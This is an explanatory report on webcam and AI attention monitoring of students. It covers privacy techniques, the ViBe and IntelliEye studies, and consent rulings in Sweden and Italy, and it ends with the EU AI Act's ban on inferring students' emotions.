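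Bodonhelyi and colleagues name several defences and leave them for future work. One is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the total of many updates. Suppose two computers agree on a secret random number, 40. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Updates of 3 and 5 then reach the server as 43 and −35, which reveal little separately but still add up to 8. The computers have to exchange extra messages, and the system needs a way to recover when somebody closes a laptop halfway through. The server also can no longer inspect one computer's update for faults or sabotage.

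Another defence, differential privacy, adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, but it partly cancels out when many people take part. If each of n computers adds noise of typical size s, the noise in their average is s/√n. With 1,000 students that is about 3% of s, but with a class of 30 it is 18%. Strong protection therefore reduces accuracy much more for a single class than for a large platform, and these detectors are not very accurate to begin with.

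Protecting gaze data has similar drawbacks. According to an interview from Ulm University, many current methods add noise, lag or other distortions, so manufacturers are unlikely to build them into consumer devices soon.

### Blurring faces and deleting frames

Some systems record students but delete the pictures after extracting what they need. *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in physical classrooms at Virginia Tech. The system blurs students' faces, reduces each body to 25 points, estimates where each student is looking, and then deletes the frames. A language model turns the remaining numbers into a timeline of each student's engagement for the instructor. The model has repeatedly classified students who looked left as distracted when they could have been looking at a second screen. The numbers can also identify students. The paper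 cites research that re-identified people from body points with 68% accuracy, although altering the movements reduced this to 8%. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a classroom trial with ten students in which a local workstation analysed faces in memory and stored no video. The instructor still received a record for each student, labelled with a number, and controlled the list that matched numbers to names.

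### What local processing protects

If video never leaves a student's computer, nobody can intercept it in transit or steal it from a server. The school can't accumulate tens of thousands of photographs of pupils at home, as the Lower Merion school district did. It also can't later run new software on recorded lessons for a purpose students have never heard of. These are large benefits for students and for relatives who walk past the camera.

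The privacy protections of local analysis depend on who controls the computer. On a school's own laptop, like those at Lower Merion, a promise to keep video on the device holds only as long as the school chooses not to ask for it.

A system can also send a detailed record without any pictures. *Augmenting Social Science Research with Multimodal Data Collection* describes collecting gaze, facial emotion and body position from 52 students who watched 12 instructional videos over a semester. This produced 4.1 million rows of data, or about 79,000 for each student. Such records can be used for more than measuring attention. *Webcam-based eye-tracking to measure visual expertise of medical students* reports a test of how well eye movements predicted students' scores at identifying pictures of tissue slides in an online course.

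### What the student still has to accept

Moving the analysis to the student's computer does not make it more accurate. A program that mistakes note-taking for boredom will make the same mistake there as on a server. Keeping no video can make the mistake harder to correct. Bodonhelyi and colleagues show the face-analysis software OpenFace marking the eyes of a person with glasses in the wrong place while reporting a confidence above 0.97. A student flagged because of such an error would need the video to prove it. The software could keep the last few minutes of video on the student's computer, where only the student could open it.

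A teacher can act on the result without seeing the video. One yes-or-no flag for each minute of a 50-minute lesson fits into seven bytes, about the space needed to store a short first name, and is enough for a teacher to lower a participation mark. Sending only the flags is excellent data minimisation when measured by volume, but they may be the data the student most wants to keep private.

The software could instead show the result only to the student, which would be a much better use of local processing than sending the teacher a list of names. Bodonhelyi and colleagues propose an assistant that summarises the last two minutes of a lecture when it detects mind wandering. If nobody else saw the result, a false alarm would briefly annoy the student but wouldn't affect their marks.

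Students may still feel pressure to accept the software. WebGazer.js, the free tracker in Sharma and colleagues' tool, needs the user's permission to open the camera, but a student who can attend the lesson only by clicking "allow" has little choice. Schools may even be more willing to require such software if they are assured that no video leaves the computer. Students would also know that the software was judging them. Bodonhelyi and colleagues mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. A student might, for example, keep a fixed expression to avoid a flag, even if the analysis runs on their own computer.

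Finally, students cannot easily check what the software sends from their computers. The camera light looks the same whether the computer is analysing the video or sending it. A student with technical skills could measure how much data was leaving the computer and might notice an unexpected stream of video. But during a video call, video may be leaving anyway, and encryption hides the contents of smaller messages.

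Published code helps because outside experts can read it, as they can with WebGazer, but they also need to know that the school is using the same version. Even Sauter and colleagues, who were running the experiment, could not find out exactly how Labvanced's tracker worked, and its developers changed it twice between April and June 2021 without warning. Federated learning makes changes routine, since the server regularly sends every computer a new model. An operator could replace a model that detects mind wandering with one that detects something else, and students would see no difference.

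Independent inspectors could check that the software in use matches the published code. The program could also show students every message in plain language before sending it. A student who saw "inattentive, 10.42 to 10.43" would at least know what the teacher was about to read, and could object that they were writing down the formula at the time.

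## ViBe: compulsory monitoring throughout a course

Students on ViBe, an Indian learning platform, see each flag as it happens. An alert covers the video and shows their webcam picture and the reason for the interruption. But they can't dispute the flag, and if the problem lasts about two seconds, the video goes back to the start of the segment.

In September 2026, Meenakshi V and colleagues published a study of undergraduates who used ViBe in an online summer internship run by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Ropar. They surveyed both learners who had quit and those who had continued. They had found no earlier research on compulsory monitoring over a whole course.

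### What a learner meets

Before the first video, learners must give ViBe access to their camera and microphone, register a photograph of their face, accept a consent form and a proctoring declaration, and switch to full screen. ViBe also checks their surroundings. VLED Lab, the IIT Ropar group behind the internship, told an earlier cohort that consent was "not optional".

While a video plays, the software keeps checking whether the learner is present, whether anyone else is, whether the face matches the photograph, and whether anything blurs or blocks the view. It also monitors the microphone for speech. It rewinds the video if it detects a second person or an unrecognised face, or if any other problem lasts about two seconds.

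Each flag also saves a webcam snapshot for instructors to review. VLED Lab assured learners that ViBe "does not continuously record videos", which can be true even if it keeps a picture of every flagged moment. In the study, one course produced 14,529 flags. If each one saved a snapshot, ViBe collected almost half as many webcam photographs as investigators found at Lower Merion, although ViBe's learners knew about the camera.

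ViBe also controls the order of the course. Learners can't skip ahead, a wrong quiz answer sends them back to the preceding video, and a low enough score can restart a whole sequence. The platform is named after Vikram and Betaal, an Indian tale whose hero has to start again after each wrong answer.

ViBe also requires proper lighting and minimal background noise, according to Vinternship's *What is ViBe?*, a guide for interns. One learner in the study reported that a video would not count as finished because of a neighbour's noise, and two of the dropouts complained about the microphone. ViBe nevertheless states on its website, "We believe in trust, not surveillance."

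### What learners complained about

The interns took an introductory course, then about a week on artificial intelligence, then a course on web development. Fifteen people who dropped out of the AI course gave usable answers to an exit survey, and 36 who had moved on to web development answered a separate one. Neither survey mentioned monitoring, but both asked learners to describe a study session from opening the course to finishing a video, which would have reminded them of the checks. Eighteen of the 51 respondents brought up monitoring, 7 of them dropouts and 11 continuing learners.

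Four of the seven dropouts gave monitoring as their main reason for leaving, but Meenakshi V and colleagues count quiz thresholds and the ban on skipping as monitoring, along with the camera and microphone. Two of the four left mainly because the software had flagged them, wrongly by their own account. One had moved their head and seen the video start again, and the other had failed the check before the first video and never came back. The other two left over rules that worked as intended, one about quiz scores and one about how learners could play the videos. Of all 15 dropouts, eight left for unrelated reasons, such as other academic commitments or videos that would not load.

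Among the 11 continuing learners, four had only praise for the monitoring, five had only complaints and two had both. One liked that it prevented multitasking, and another that it kept learners working "obediently". The complaints were about how the software reacted to ordinary behaviour. It sent one learner's video back when they drank water, and reported a second face when another learner was alone. One of the two with mixed views wrote that ViBe "creates a studious environment and helps us focus", but also that the software flagged their identity as doubtful when they took notes.

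The researchers also had a log of 14,529 camera flags from 448 students in the web development course. The median student in the log had 20 flags, the mean was 32.4 and the highest total was 253. All but one of the flags came from face recognition, which compares a learner with the reference photograph. The log therefore seems to record mainly doubts about who was at the computer, not whether they were paying attention.

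Nobody recorded whether each flag was correct, so the log doesn't show how many were false. Most could have been false, even with a good detector, if few students were inattentive. The log also leaves out students who were never flagged, and its totals aren't adjusted for how long each student watched.

The totals also depend on how strictly the software matches faces. The developers made matching stricter on 17 June 2026, and the log contains 18 flags from before that date and 14,511 from after it. More students may have reached the course by then, which would account for some of the increase. But under stricter matching, a student who sits exactly as before may also get new flags.

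Responses to a compulsory survey at the end of the course were more favourable. Up to 634 learners answered each question. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.64 for whether the checkpoints were worth it and 3.72 for how easy they found studying while monitored. Learners who had quit the course did not take the survey. The study also does not report how the answers were spread, so the averages could hide a split. For example, the average would be 3.72 if 68% of learners gave the top mark and 32% gave the lowest.

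For 103 learners, the researchers could compare survey answers with how often ViBe flagged them per minute of viewing. Learners with more flags found studying under monitoring only slightly harder, and the correlation of −0.13 could easily be chance. Such a weak link would fit the idea that one severe interruption matters more than many small ones. But a sample this small would miss a true correlation of −0.2 about half the time, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

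### Whether learners accepted being watched

Meenakshi V and colleagues conclude that learners objected to false flags and the harsh response that followed, not to being observed in principle. None of the 18 learners who raised monitoring wrote that it should not exist. The complaints are believable because learners who left, learners who stayed and learners who answered the final survey all described similar incidents, and the researchers had little reason to exaggerate faults in a platform they had built.

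The absence of an objection in principle is much weaker evidence. Students had to consent to being watched in order to take the course, so anyone who refused would not have received either survey. Even in a random sample of 18 people, about 15% of the population could hold a view that nobody in the sample held. This sample was far from random, and a single researcher classified all the answers. The researchers acknowledge these problems, but their conclusion still states the finding quite firmly.

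The researchers declare that they developed ViBe, but some of them also had a role in the internship. VLED Lab's *About the Program* describes the internship as guided by Sudarshan Iyengar, one of the study's authors, and mentions recommendations for strong performers. IIT Ropar's (2025) guide for the previous winter's interns lists another author, Jinal Gupta, among the staff to contact for a day's leave.

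The continuing learners were therefore commenting on software built by people who could affect their prospects. The researchers told them that their answers would not affect their grades or standing, which should have helped them speak freely. Even so, it is easier to complain about a specific fault, such as a video that restarts when you drink water, than to tell a professor that the whole system is wrong.

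No ethics board reviewed the study. The surveys were voluntary, but to use the platform's records the researchers relied on the consent learners gave at enrolment. A board might have asked whether consent required to take a course could also cover research on the learners.

The study also had no comparison group without monitoring, so it can't show whether ViBe kept more learners in the course than it drove out.

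### IntelliEye: a similar tool that learners could refuse

In *IntelliEye*, Robal, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested a tool that learners could switch off at any time. They added it to the videos in an introductory aeronautical engineering course that Delft University of Technology ran online and opened to anyone. The trial lasted 74 days in late 2017.

IntelliEye ran in the learner's browser. Four times a second, it checked whether it could find a face, whether the mouse was moving and whether the video was in a visible tab. It based its decision on the last five seconds of readings, giving more weight to the most recent. A hidden tab counted as inattention, as did a missing face unless the mouse was moving. The mouse exception prevented some false flags.

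The designers had first compared two free programs with an expensive eye tracker, using 20 volunteers who acted out things people do in front of a computer. The program they chose was right in 77.8% as many cases as the eye tracker. The other, WebGazer, which Sharma and colleagues later used to send gaze coordinates, was right in 14.8% as many.

IntelliEye kept camera images on the learner's computer. To study the tool, however, the researchers had it send their server a message whenever a spell of inattention began or ended, and they combined these messages with the course's own records of each learner. IntelliEye could work without sending the messages, but during the trial the researchers had a record of learners' lapses.

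Of the 2,612 learners who visited the course, 2,049 had a suitable computer. Only 658 of those, or 32%, used IntelliEye, and 35 used it in three or more sessions. Learners who switched it off for good were asked why, and 379 gave a reason. The most common was that they did not need it (35%), followed by a camera that did not work (22%) and privacy (17%). One learner wrote, "I feel awkward being observed and controlled." The privacy figure may be a little low, because the researchers counted a learner who covered the camera on purpose as having a camera that did not work.

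IntelliEye was optional, and two thirds of learners never used it, some of them because they objected to being watched. Nobody raised this objection on ViBe. The courses differed in many ways, though India supplied more of IntelliEye's learners than any other country. A likely explanation is that learners who objected to being watched could switch IntelliEye off, but could avoid ViBe's monitoring only by staying away from the course.

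Learners' reasons for rejecting IntelliEye also give some support to the ViBe researchers. Sixty-one said it worked badly or its alerts disturbed them, almost as many as the 64 who cited privacy, and people can object on both grounds.

Robal and colleagues also tested how learners reacted to different alerts. They assigned each learner at random to one of three: the video paused, a bell rang repeatedly, or a red border flashed around the picture. The first column of figures covers sessions that began with IntelliEye switched on, and the other two cover the 105 learners who used it more than once:

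| Alert | Sessions in which learners left it on | Alerts per minute, earlier sessions | Alerts per minute, later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 39% | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Bell | 39% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Red border | 52% | 2.86 | 2.13 |

Learners put up with the red border more often than the pause or the bell, but they also ignored it more. In their earlier sessions, a spell of inattention lasted 3.7 minutes on average with the border and about half a minute with the pause or the bell. The only statistically clear difference in the number of alerts was between the bell and the border.

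It is less clear whether the stronger alerts made learners pay more attention. IntelliEye detected faces and open tabs, so learners could avoid the bell by keeping their face in view while thinking about something else. The number of alerts did not fall significantly over time with any of the three types of alert. In the blog post *IntelliEye*, Hauff (2018), one of the designers, reports no significant change in learning outcomes either, though she notes that these were hard to measure in such a short trial.

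### How much a false flag costs

IntelliEye and ViBe both react within about two seconds, but in very different ways. After pausing a video, IntelliEye resumed it automatically once the learner's face was back. It rewound the video by 10 seconds after a lapse of more than 10 seconds, by 3 seconds after a lapse of 1.5 to 10 seconds, and not at all after a shorter one. The designers wanted learners to restart at a point they still remembered. They also recognised that a mistaken pause does more harm than a mistaken red border.

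ViBe goes back to the start of the segment however short the lapse was. Meenakshi V and colleagues did not measure how much time this costs, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose that flags arrive at random, and that after each one the learner has to watch the segment again from the beginning. The learner can finish only by getting through the whole segment without a flag. The average viewing time is then:

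viewing time = g × (e^(L/g) − 1)

Here L is the length of the segment, g is the average time between flags, and e is about 2.718. For a five-minute segment, compared with a rule that always goes back 10 seconds, the results are:

| Average time between flags | Viewing time, back to the start | Viewing time, back 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
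| 2.5 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

The actual burden on ViBe learners may be lower. The platform only stops them from skipping past the furthest point they have watched, so after a rewind they may be able to skip ahead to that point. But one learner reported having to watch the same lecture again.

The calculation also shows that a harsher response requires a more accurate detector. Doubling the number of flags makes little difference with a 10-second rewind, but can double the time a learner needs with a full rewind. With full rewinds at IntelliEye's average of one alert every 36 seconds, a five-minute segment would take almost 42 hours. ViBe must flag learners much less often than that, but a small change in its settings could still add a lot of time.

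Lost time can have further consequences when a course has deadlines. Under Vinternship's *Support and Resolution Protocol* for a cohort in early 2026, the programme would automatically remove interns who both completed less than 3.33% of the ViBe course a day (about 33 of its 1,006 items) and ranked in the bottom 10% for engagement. According to VLED Lab, interns could not appeal against such a removal.

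The winter cohort had to complete 10% of the course a day for most of its schedule, and IIT Ropar warned that missing a milestone could end the internship. VLED Lab said the penalty points for flags did not count towards an intern's evaluation. But if the summer internship kept similar deadlines, a learner with a poor camera or a noisy home could have fallen behind because of rewinds alone.

### Whether a gentler response would be enough

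Meenakshi V and colleagues treat the "tipping point" at which monitoring becomes a barrier to learning as a matter of proportionality. They propose replacing most rewinds with a pause that the learner can dismiss. ViBe would record each dismissal, show it to the instructor, and rewind only for repeated problems or doubts about identity. They also want ViBe to warn learners before it locks a video, and to be more tolerant in the check before the first video. They have not tested these changes.

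A pause that learners could dismiss would have spared the person drinking water a lot of trouble. But the exception for identity could be very large, since all but one of the flags in the log came from face recognition. The learner whose notes caused an "identity issue" might still lose their place. If the instructor can see dismissals, a learner who correctly dismisses 20 false flags could also look like someone who ignored 20 warnings, and would need some way to correct the record.

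Legal proportionality also applies to the monitoring itself, not just the penalty. A gentler response to each flag would reduce the harm, but the camera and microphone would still run through every lesson and instructors would still get snapshots. IIT Ropar would have to show that the monitoring helped learners, which neither the ViBe study nor the IntelliEye trial did, and that nothing less intrusive would be enough.

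ViBe's quizzes already offer a less intrusive way to check attention. A learner who misses something important is likely to get a question wrong, and the platform sends them back to the video, while a learner who looks away but understands the material can carry on. Quizzes can't confirm who is answering, and VLED Lab gives academic integrity as one reason for the monitoring, but that is a reason to check identity when a learner takes a quiz, not to watch their face throughout every video. The penalty for a wrong answer would also have to be reasonable, since one of the four dropouts who blamed monitoring had left because of the score threshold.

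## Whether students can freely consent: the Skellefteå ruling and student surveys

In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority ruled that consent to a face recognition trial at a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, was invalid, even though the school had asked families for permission, let pupils refuse, and told them they could change their minds. By contrast, learners could not take the ViBe course without accepting its monitoring.

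### Face recognition at a classroom door

Datainspektionen's full decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), describes a three-week trial with 22 pupils at an upper secondary school. A camera filmed the pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared the pictures with photographs of their faces that the school already held. The school kept the face data and names on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. The local school board wanted to save time. It estimated that taking attendance used 10 minutes of every lesson, or 17,280 hours a year across the school, and it had found mistakes in the manual records.

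On paper, the consent procedure in Skellefteå was close to ideal. Pupils' guardians gave explicit permission. Teachers took attendance in the usual way for pupils who did not want to take part, and participants could withdraw at any time.

The authority concluded that pupils and guardians could not freely agree to a control measure of this kind, because pupils depend on their school for grades, study grants and the chance of a job or further study, and many of them are children. It accepted that consent can work for some things, such as photographs for a school directory. It considered attendance different because schools have a legal duty to record it and the record matters a great deal to the pupil.

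It also found that the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways, so face recognition was disproportionate and used more personal data than that required. This finding would have applied even if all 22 pupils had freely consented, because a roll call would still have been enough.

The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. The maximum for a Swedish public body was 10 million kronor, but the authority treated the small number of pupils and the short trial as mitigating factors. This was its first fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, according to *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, a statement from the authority under its present name, IMY. The board had also failed to assess the risks to pupils properly, and the GDPR makes no exception for trials.

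The authority ruled against the board on both points even though the computer was offline, which shows that a school can break the law with pictures that never leave its computer. The case is not a direct test of analysis on a student's own laptop, because the computer belonged to the school and the authority did not examine the security of the data.

The school appealed, but in June 2021 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm upheld the fine and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The school could still have appealed to Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court.

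Panopticon's *Facial recognition*, a post on a legal blog, accepts that automating the register was a weak reason for such an intrusive measure, but argues that valid consent to a school trial of this kind must surely be possible. The challenge is fair, because the decision does not mention any pupil who felt pressured or suffered for refusing. But a pupil who agreed only to stay on good terms with a teacher is unlikely to have told the authority. The ruling protects that pupil, but overrides the choice of any pupils who were happy to take part.

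### From attendance to attention

A school that measures attention has the same power over its pupils as one that takes attendance, and its judgment may affect them more because it is harder to dispute. Classmates can confirm that a pupil wrongly marked absent was in class, but they can't confirm what a pupil with a low attention score was thinking.

The Skellefteå case concerned attendance, which a roll call records perfectly well, whereas a lecturer with 200 silent students has no equally simple way to measure attention throughout a lesson. A university could therefore argue that its camera provides something a less intrusive method can't, but it would still have to show that the camera works and that a quiz wouldn't be enough.

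Skellefteå's software also identified pupils by their faces, and the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. ViBe's face matching would fall under that rule in the EU, but a program that only measures how far the eyelids droop may not. However, the authority first rejected the consent under the ordinary rules for all personal data, so that part of the decision would still apply if a school removed the face recognition.

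Finally, the Swedish pupils were at school and many were children, whereas university students are adults who chose to enrol and may be attending from home. A more recent Italian case deals with adult students and their own webcams.

### Webcam checks in an Italian online course

eCampus is an Italian online university that offered live webinars for people qualifying as teachers, with 400 to 500 students in each. At first it checked attendance with a pop-up that students had to answer. In April 2024 it added face recognition, arguing that the pop-up could not prove that students were really taking part. The lecturer could start a check at any moment, and more than once in a lesson. Each student then took a webcam picture, which software compared with a photograph they had registered earlier. The result went to the university and not to the lecturer.

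eCampus told students in its privacy notice that they could not attend without consenting. It argued that they were still free to refuse, because other centres offered the course in person. The Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026). It relied on guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that a provider can't make consent free by pointing to somebody else's service, because a student's freedom would then depend on what competitors offered.

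The university has to pay €50,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor sanctions eCampus on facial recognition in online training*. It had stopped using the system in November 2024 and gone back to the pop-up, which casts doubt on whether it had needed face recognition.

The authority had also rejected consent as a basis in an earlier case about exams. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that the authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its webcam proctoring. Garante Privacy notes that Italian courts have since upheld the decision.

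eCampus was checking who was present, not whether they were paying attention. Still, the case shows that the problem with consent is not limited to children or to cameras on school premises.

### Consent under unequal power, and the other legal grounds

The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if a public authority is asking. The EDPB's guidelines on consent still allow it in some cases. For example, a public school may ask students whether it can print their photographs in a student magazine, as long as those who refuse lose nothing. But the EDPB doubts that employees can freely agree to cameras that monitor them at work, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Attention monitoring is much more like the workplace camera, since the person who receives the result may also decide the student's marks.

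The school has to prove that consent was free. It also generally can't make a service conditional on data that the service doesn't need. A lecturer can teach without knowing anybody's attention score, so a university that lets students attend only if they accept scoring will struggle to show that they consented freely.

Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data, and a school could try several others:

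- **Public task.** This covers work in the public interest that the law gives an organisation to do. Datainspektionen accepted it for ordinary attendance records, and Garante Privacy applied it to private universities as well as public ones.
- **Legal obligation.** A school can use this ground only if a law requires it to process the data. A duty to record who attended is not a duty to measure how well they concentrated.
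- **Contract.** The data must be necessary to deliver what the student signed up for, in the way that a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel.
- **Legitimate interests.** A private company or university may weigh its own interests against the student's. Public authorities can't use this ground when they carry out their official tasks.

Public task is the most likely legal ground for a school or university, but the monitoring must still be necessary for the task, and a serious intrusion needs a clearer basis in law. eCampus relied on official guidelines under which course providers had to verify that students took part. The Italian authority ruled that these guidelines, which did not mention biometric checks, could not justify them. A school that wanted to score attention would also have to show that the scores were accurate enough to be necessary for its task.

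For face recognition, the GDPR sets a further condition, such as explicit consent or a specific law that serves an important public interest. Explicit consent must be expressly stated, for example in a signed form or an email, but it must also be freely given, so a clearer statement of consent would not have solved the problem in Skellefteå.

### Parents, and other people in the home

According to the EDPB, when an online service relies on a younger child's consent, a parent must approve it, and the service must make reasonable efforts to verify that approval. This requirement doesn't make the parent's agreement free, as the Skellefteå ruling on guardians' consent showed. A parent may also worry that refusing will mark the child out as difficult.

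The Council of Europe reached a similar view in draft guidelines on children's data in education. It considered the imbalance of power even greater when a child is involved, and advised schools to rely on a basis other than consent, set out in law, for routine uses of data.

A British school made two further mistakes with face recognition. In March 2023 it wrote to parents, letting them opt their children out, and it treated silence as consent until November. The UK regulator reprimanded the school, according to Biometric Update's *UK school reprimanded by ICO for using facial recognition without DPIA*. The school also never asked the pupils, most of whom were old enough to decide for themselves.

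Other people in the home usually aren't asked for consent. A student can't consent on behalf of a flatmate or a grandmother, and software that looks for a second person has to analyse that person's image too. Ohio State University's *Student Webcam Use in Online Learning* (2025), a review of research, cites a survey of 1,353 Romanian students in which 10.3% avoided using their webcams because others might walk into view. Deleting the images immediately would protect those people from a leak, but the software would still have analysed their images without their consent.

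### The contrast with American law

American law gives students less opportunity to refuse. The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, mostly controls who can see a record once it exists. It does not generally require a school to get consent before creating an attention score. The school can often share the score without consent, too, if the software company receiving it is under the school's direct control. Parents hold the rights under this law until the student turns 18 or starts college.

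Some states have stricter rules for biometric data. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private company must give written notice and get a written release before it scans someone's face geometry, and people can sue if it doesn't. But the Act doesn't cover public schools, and federal courts have also exempted several private universities because their work with student loans makes them financial institutions under federal law. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's test for an imbalance of power. European regulators distrust consent that is a condition of employment, but the Act allows an employer to require a signed release for a job.

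### What students say about cameras

When students can choose, few leave their cameras on all the time. *Learning in Pyjamas* (Succi, Nobile and colleagues, 2024), a survey of Swiss university students, found that only 6% always did so. It also found that 19% had a dedicated place to study and 75% attended in pyjamas or gym clothes. Ohio State University reports that the survey had 727 respondents and that 57% attended from their bedrooms.

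ESCP Business School's *Learning in Pyjamas*, an article about the same survey, reports that students also tend to keep their cameras off when most of the class does. Duarte and Surugiu (2026) surveyed 1,085 Portuguese and Romanian students, who kept their cameras off mainly for comfort, for privacy and to reduce social pressure.

These surveys are about being seen by other people. A student who doesn't want classmates to see their pyjamas might not mind software that shows nobody the video, while another who is happy to chat on camera with friends might hate being scored. The 6% is therefore good evidence against making students appear on screen, but it doesn't measure how many would refuse attention monitoring.

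*You Must Have Your Webcam On for the Entire Duration* (Gordon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 44 computing students in Ireland and found that 79.5% opposed compulsory webcams in class. However, 84% supported CCTV in public places, so they were not against cameras in general. The survey also found that 70.4% opposed letting AI log a student out of an exam for behaviour it flagged as suspicious. These students understood the technology better than most, but 44 volunteers can't represent students as a whole.

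The most relevant survey is reported in *Ethical Considerations and Student Perceptions of Engagement Data in Learning Analytics*, by Karimov, Saarela and colleagues. It covers "engagement data", a broad term that includes logins, chat messages and facial expressions. The 108 respondents had experience of online classes, and 64 of them lived in Switzerland and 17 in Finland. Half had postgraduate degrees, and many were recruited through a cybersecurity school.

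On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated their comfort with a dashboard of their own engagement data at 3.88 on average. The average was 3.83 for a teacher's dashboard but only 3.15 for one that other students could see. Vonage's formula, which broadcasts everyone's score to the whole call, would therefore be a poor choice even for students who don't mind a teacher knowing their score.

Facial expressions caused much more concern. Of the 108 respondents, 55 chose the highest level of concern about a camera collecting their facial expressions during online classes. Yet about 74% had no ethical objection to the collection and use of engagement data in general. At least 27 people, a quarter of the sample, must be in both groups, and a university that asked only the general question would have counted them as supporters.

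### Why acceptance in a survey is not consent

Consent comes from a particular person for a particular purpose, so if 90% of a class would accept monitoring, the other 10% have still not agreed to it. A survey can help a university decide whether a tool is worth offering, but it can't replace asking each student.

The answers also depend on the situation in which students are asked. The 31 students who mostly accepted gaze tracking had volunteered for a paid study with no marks at stake. A student whose lecturer asks the same question on the first day of a compulsory course may wonder whether refusing will count against them.

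Students' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of consent. Ohio State University cites a survey of 3,610 German students in which about a third used their webcams only when they had to. In a class with compulsory cameras, these students would look as willing as those who leave their cameras on by choice.

Consent also has to be informed. In Karimov and colleagues' survey, 42 respondents reported receiving no information from their learning platform about how it would collect and use engagement data. The average rating for understanding what the platform measured and how it calculated the results was only 2.88 out of 5. The respondents were unusually well educated and were chosen for their familiarity with this kind of data, so other students are likely to understand less about what they are accepting.

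### What would make refusal real

Monitoring should be off until the student turns it on. The request for consent should be separate from enrolment and preferably come from someone who doesn't mark the student's work. It should also let a student accept a live prompt without agreeing to let the university store the results or use them for research.

Students who refuse monitoring should get the same live lesson from their school, the same chance to ask questions and the same help if they fall behind. UNC Charlotte's *Recommendations for Webcam and Respondus Monitor Use in the Classroom* advises lecturers to make cameras optional in ordinary online classes and suggests live polls as another way to check attention. For exams, however, students who don't want to use a webcam must ask for an alternative in advance, and the lecturer can decide whether to grant it. If attention monitoring worked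 this way, students would have to explain a crowded flat or a medical condition to the lecturer whose opinion they were worried about.

Refusing must have no effect on grades, including marks for participation. The simplest way to ensure this is to hide the scores and the list of students who refused from anyone who grades. OpenEduCat's dashboard does the opposite by marking students in grey when their cameras are off. If everyone else in the class has agreed, being the only student marked in grey may be enough to make someone give in.

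Students who can start the monitoring with one click should be able to end it just as easily, even in the middle of a lesson. The school should also delete the earlier results. One of Karimov and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I want to be able to delete all data related to me."

Following these rules would not guarantee valid consent, since Skellefteå followed most of them and still lost. The authority contrasted attendance records with school photographs because a pupil has much less to fear from refusing to be photographed. The case for consent to attention monitoring is therefore strongest when the tool shows its result only to the student. The school then has no score to reward or punish, and a student who refuses is turning down a study aid. Even then, consent would not make an inaccurate tool useful or lift the EU's ban on inferring students' emotions.

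### Students who would not opt in

Opt-in monitoring may miss the students who most need help, because someone who has lost interest in a course is unlikely to volunteer for software that would reveal it. Few learners on the Delft course kept using IntelliEye when they had the choice.

Letting students opt in can also distort a class-level attention score. Suppose that 20 students in a class of 30 are attentive and 10 are not, and that 12 of the attentive students opt in but only 2 of the others do. A perfect detector would report that 12 of 14 students, or 86%, were attentive, when the true figure was 67%. The score would change little if only two students were missing, but when most of the inattentive students are missing, it can mislead the lecturer into carrying on as if nearly everyone were following.

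Unfairness is also a risk. Karimov and colleagues cite American research in which Black students reported less trust in their institutions and were less likely to respond to a request about their data. If such students don't take part, developers will train and test their software on everyone else, and it may work less well for the students who were already wary of it.

These problems are real, but they justify compulsory monitoring only if the monitoring helps. Ohio State University cites a study of 452 students in India in which compulsory webcam use was associated with high engagement. But having a private room was part of the same pattern, so better conditions at home could explain some of the difference. Compulsion can also discourage the students it is meant to reach. When Karimov and colleagues asked respondents how learning about their engagement scores had changed their participation,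 16 reported joining in more discussions, but 8 reported taking part less because of anxiety or discomfort.

A school can look for struggling students without making anyone accept a camera. It can already identify many of them from missed assignments and wrong quiz answers, and a tutor can ask them what is wrong. A student who has stopped following the course may be more willing to tell a tutor than to have a camera detect it. Students who want an attention monitor could still choose one.

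## The European Union's ban on inferring students' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, EU law has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements, even if the students agree. The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers software that labels students as bored, but it is much less certain that it covers software that labels them as inattentive.

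### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) applies to workplaces as well as education. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Both the company that sells the software and the school that runs it can therefore break the law.
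2. The system identifies or infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an education institution.
4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The guidelines also limit the ban to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, following the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The ban therefore covers software that infers a student's mood from the way they type, but not software that infers it from the wording of a chat message.

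The term "education institution" covers public and private institutions that teach students of any age, including online, so the ban still applies when university students attend from home. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority had already said in October 2024 that distance learning was covered.

The ban has narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses. A medical use must involve a certified medical device, and the guidelines give the example of helping students with autism. They rule out software that measures students' well-being, motivation or satisfaction with their learning, and even software meant to detect burnout or depression. The safety exception is limited to protecting life and health. An employer may monitor the concentration of someone handling dangerous machines or chemicals, and the same reasoning might cover a student using a lathe, but not one watching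 a lecture at home.

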